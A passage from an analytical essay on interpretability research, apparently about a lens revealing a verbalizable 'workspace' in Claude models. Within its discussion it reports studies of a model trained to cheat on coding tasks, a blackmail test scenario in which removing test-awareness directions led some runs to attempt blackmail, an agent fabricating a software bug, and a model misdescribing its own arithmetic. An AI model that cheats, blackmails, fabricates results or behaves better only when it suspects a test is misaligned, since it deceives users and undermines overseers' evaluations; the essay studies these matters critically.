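Both results fit Cummins's view that a part has a function relative to an analysis of some capacity. The direction for "Spanish" helps explain how the model reports a language, but has no known role in how it writes one. Whether the direction is psychologically relevant therefore depends on the capacity in question.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the difference as one between flexible and automatic processing. To test this more broadly, they removed activity along the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. On fourteen tasks, the model could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a text and pick the odd one out. It became much worse at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets. It also became worse at arithmetic problems, but the decline was much smaller when it could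 write out its working.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic says that the model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". That claim is too broad, because the model could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, which is a higher-order function by most standards. It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks are flexible and which are automatic. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not needing it. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

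### A workspace or a collection of words

"Workspace" is a psychological term. According to *global workspace theory*, the brain does most of its processing in separate, specialised systems, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does something similar, but they take no position on whether language models have experiences.

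Two of the theory's main developers, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, were largely persuaded. Their response, written with colleagues at Anthropic's invitation, appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which also includes Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. Dehaene and Naccache point out an important difference from the brain, where they expect a workspace to have its own neurons with long connections. The J-space's directions instead run through the same units that carry everything else. If the J-space is a component, it is the kind Weiskopf defends, which we can identify by its role and test by intervention but cannot cut out.

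In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues doubt that the J-space is one thing. They separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for reasoning and report, and they think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the theory's sense, connecting separate modules. If representations useful for arithmetic and for stories became available through unrelated mechanisms, only the weakest claim would be true.

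Some of the experiments bear on shared mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that seemed best at copying lens directions from one position to another. The model's rate of reporting a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%, whereas disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Disabling the selected heads changed the model's most probable next word at only 5% of positions, so these heads seem to matter much more to this kind of report than to ordinary prediction. Butlin and colleagues reply that the heads were chosen by average scores, so each might carry only some of the directions.

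Limited capacity is another sign of unity, because contents that share a limited space should displace one another. As the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of those already read appeared in the lens at any point. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals soon disappeared. However, the lens can detect only concepts with their own direction, so the true number may be higher.

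Researchers could test for a unified stream more directly by filling the J-space with material from one task and checking whether performance on an unrelated task suffers. There is some evidence that it does, since the model had difficulty solving a multi-step sum silently while also holding another concept in mind, though Dehaene and Naccache call the effect moderate.

The direction for a single word may not have the same role in every layer. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that implied France without naming it, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Dehaene and Naccache report that removing the direction for "France" from later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from earlier workspace layers barely affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to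 avoid it. The direction thus helps to produce the word in later layers and to hold it back in earlier ones. "Thinking of France" would be a reasonable description of both, but it would hide this difference.

### From words to beliefs and intentions

Lists of words are much weaker evidence for attitudes than for concepts. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, and the lens readings included "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The model had apparently recognised that someone was trying to trick it. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer ordinary programming requests, the readings included "fake", "fraud" and "secretly", which they interpret as representing deceptive intent.

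The same two words, "fake" and "fraud", therefore appear in one case when a model detects a deception and in the other when it is supposedly planning one. The words alone don't distinguish "these results are fake" from "I will fake the results". In the programming example, the researchers had first trained the model on documents about cheating and then let it practise, and the suspicious words were already common before the practice began. They might have been the start of an intention, or only an association with what the model had read. Replacing the direction for "fake" and checking whether the model then wrote honest code would help to decide which.

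The lens does not provide all that Chalmers asks for. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats activity as a bag of concepts, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all be present without any indication of how they are related. A belief needs that relation, and it also needs something that makes it a belief rather than a wish or a supposition. They also cite work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the same directions represent an emotion whether the user, a character in a story or the assistant has it. We therefore could not infer from strong activity along the direction for fear who is afraid, or whether anyone is.

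The case for attributing an attitude is stronger when an intervention changes what the model does. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an office assistant that learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", it said so in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

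Something in those directions therefore contributed to the model's good behaviour, though the model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. Calling that something "awareness of being tested" goes slightly beyond the evidence, because removing "fake" may also have changed how the model judged other things in the story. An intervention that isolated awareness of tests would change whether the model treated its situation as a test without affecting its ability to recognise a forged invoice.

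Removing lens directions also affects how models describe experience. Sonnet 4.5 normally uses the language of feeling when asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, but after the removal its descriptions became detached and mechanical. Its descriptions of other people became just as flat, such as when it had to imagine someone opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The directions evidently support writing about experience in general, so we can't conclude from this result that the removal disabled something the model was introspecting on, or determine whether the model has any experience to report.

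### How a human term can fit the behaviour and none of the operations

One reason is that psychological terms often group behaviour by its success, and different operations can succeed at the same task. For example, Cummins describes two machines that multiply, only one of which carries digits.

Terms we use for people also rest on assumptions about what else a person can do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review research on whether language models have a *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. A child who predicts that this person will expect chocolate has understood that beliefs can be false. For a study by Michal Kosinski, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tests, and GPT-4 solved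 about as many as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent. The person can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5, an older model, often still answered that she would expect chocolate. Pi and colleagues found that many such mistakes disappeared when they stated explicitly that the person can see what is in the bag. Perhaps the model could work out what someone believes from what she sees, but failed to work out what she sees. If so, these mistakes don't show that it was matching familiar stories and had no operation for tracking beliefs.

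Neither result identifies an operation, because both concern only what the models wrote. Researchers could get better evidence by finding activity that represents what the character believes is in the bag and changing the represented belief from chocolate to popcorn, while leaving the activity that represents the bag's actual contents unchanged. If "belief" names a component, the model should then change its answers about where the character will look, what she will say and whether she will be surprised, but not about what is in the bag. If only one of the answers about the character changed, the activity would have a narrower role than "belief" suggests.

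We have another reason to be cautious with language models. They learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so they can learn the human description of a method without learning the method itself. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku told Lindsey and colleagues that it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, but their attribution graph showed a different method.

### The case for human terms

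The best argument that psychological descriptions do hold for a network's parts is that psychological terms have led researchers to parts they would not otherwise have found. Gurnee and colleagues selected directions only for their tendency to make the model say certain words. The model might not have used those directions to reason silently, but in many tasks it did. People also need to hold an intermediate result where different processes can use it, so perhaps brains and networks have arrived at similar solutions. Even Bechtel, who expects mental operations to need a new vocabulary, allows that operations inside the mind could resemble what people do.

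The idea of a workspace also led to a surprising prediction. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task and asked for them. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

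Removing 176 directions for words such as "honestly" and "ethical" raised the trained model's score back up to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. The improvement therefore depended on those directions, while whatever honesty the model had before training did not. On a second test, where the model's instructions included a hidden order to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing a smaller set of similar directions only narrowed the gap between the trained and untrained models from 0.33 to 0.25. "Honesty" is thus a fair description of what improved on both tests, but no single set of these directions accounts for it.

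Butlin and colleagues raise an objection that applies to the whole approach. The lens picks out directions with a large average effect on the model's output, so we should expect them to be unusually influential inside the model too, even if they have little else in common. The method also starts from the model's vocabulary, which guarantees that every direction has a label, so labels like "spider" and "Spanish" are no evidence that the network is organised in human terms. The swaps do provide evidence, because they could have failed and sometimes did. At any point in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activity.

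In arithmetic, a human description can fit a network's intermediate steps but may not fit the operations within each step. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At successive depths in the network, the most prominent number in the lens was 21, then 42, then 49, and separate interventions confirmed that the model used the intermediate values at about those depths. A person who worked out the bracket, doubled it and added seven would go through the same numbers in the same order, so "It added 4 and 17 first" describes the model's steps as well as its answer. But the lens does not show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. If Opus 4.5 adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, breaking that step down further would reveal operations that are not taught in school.
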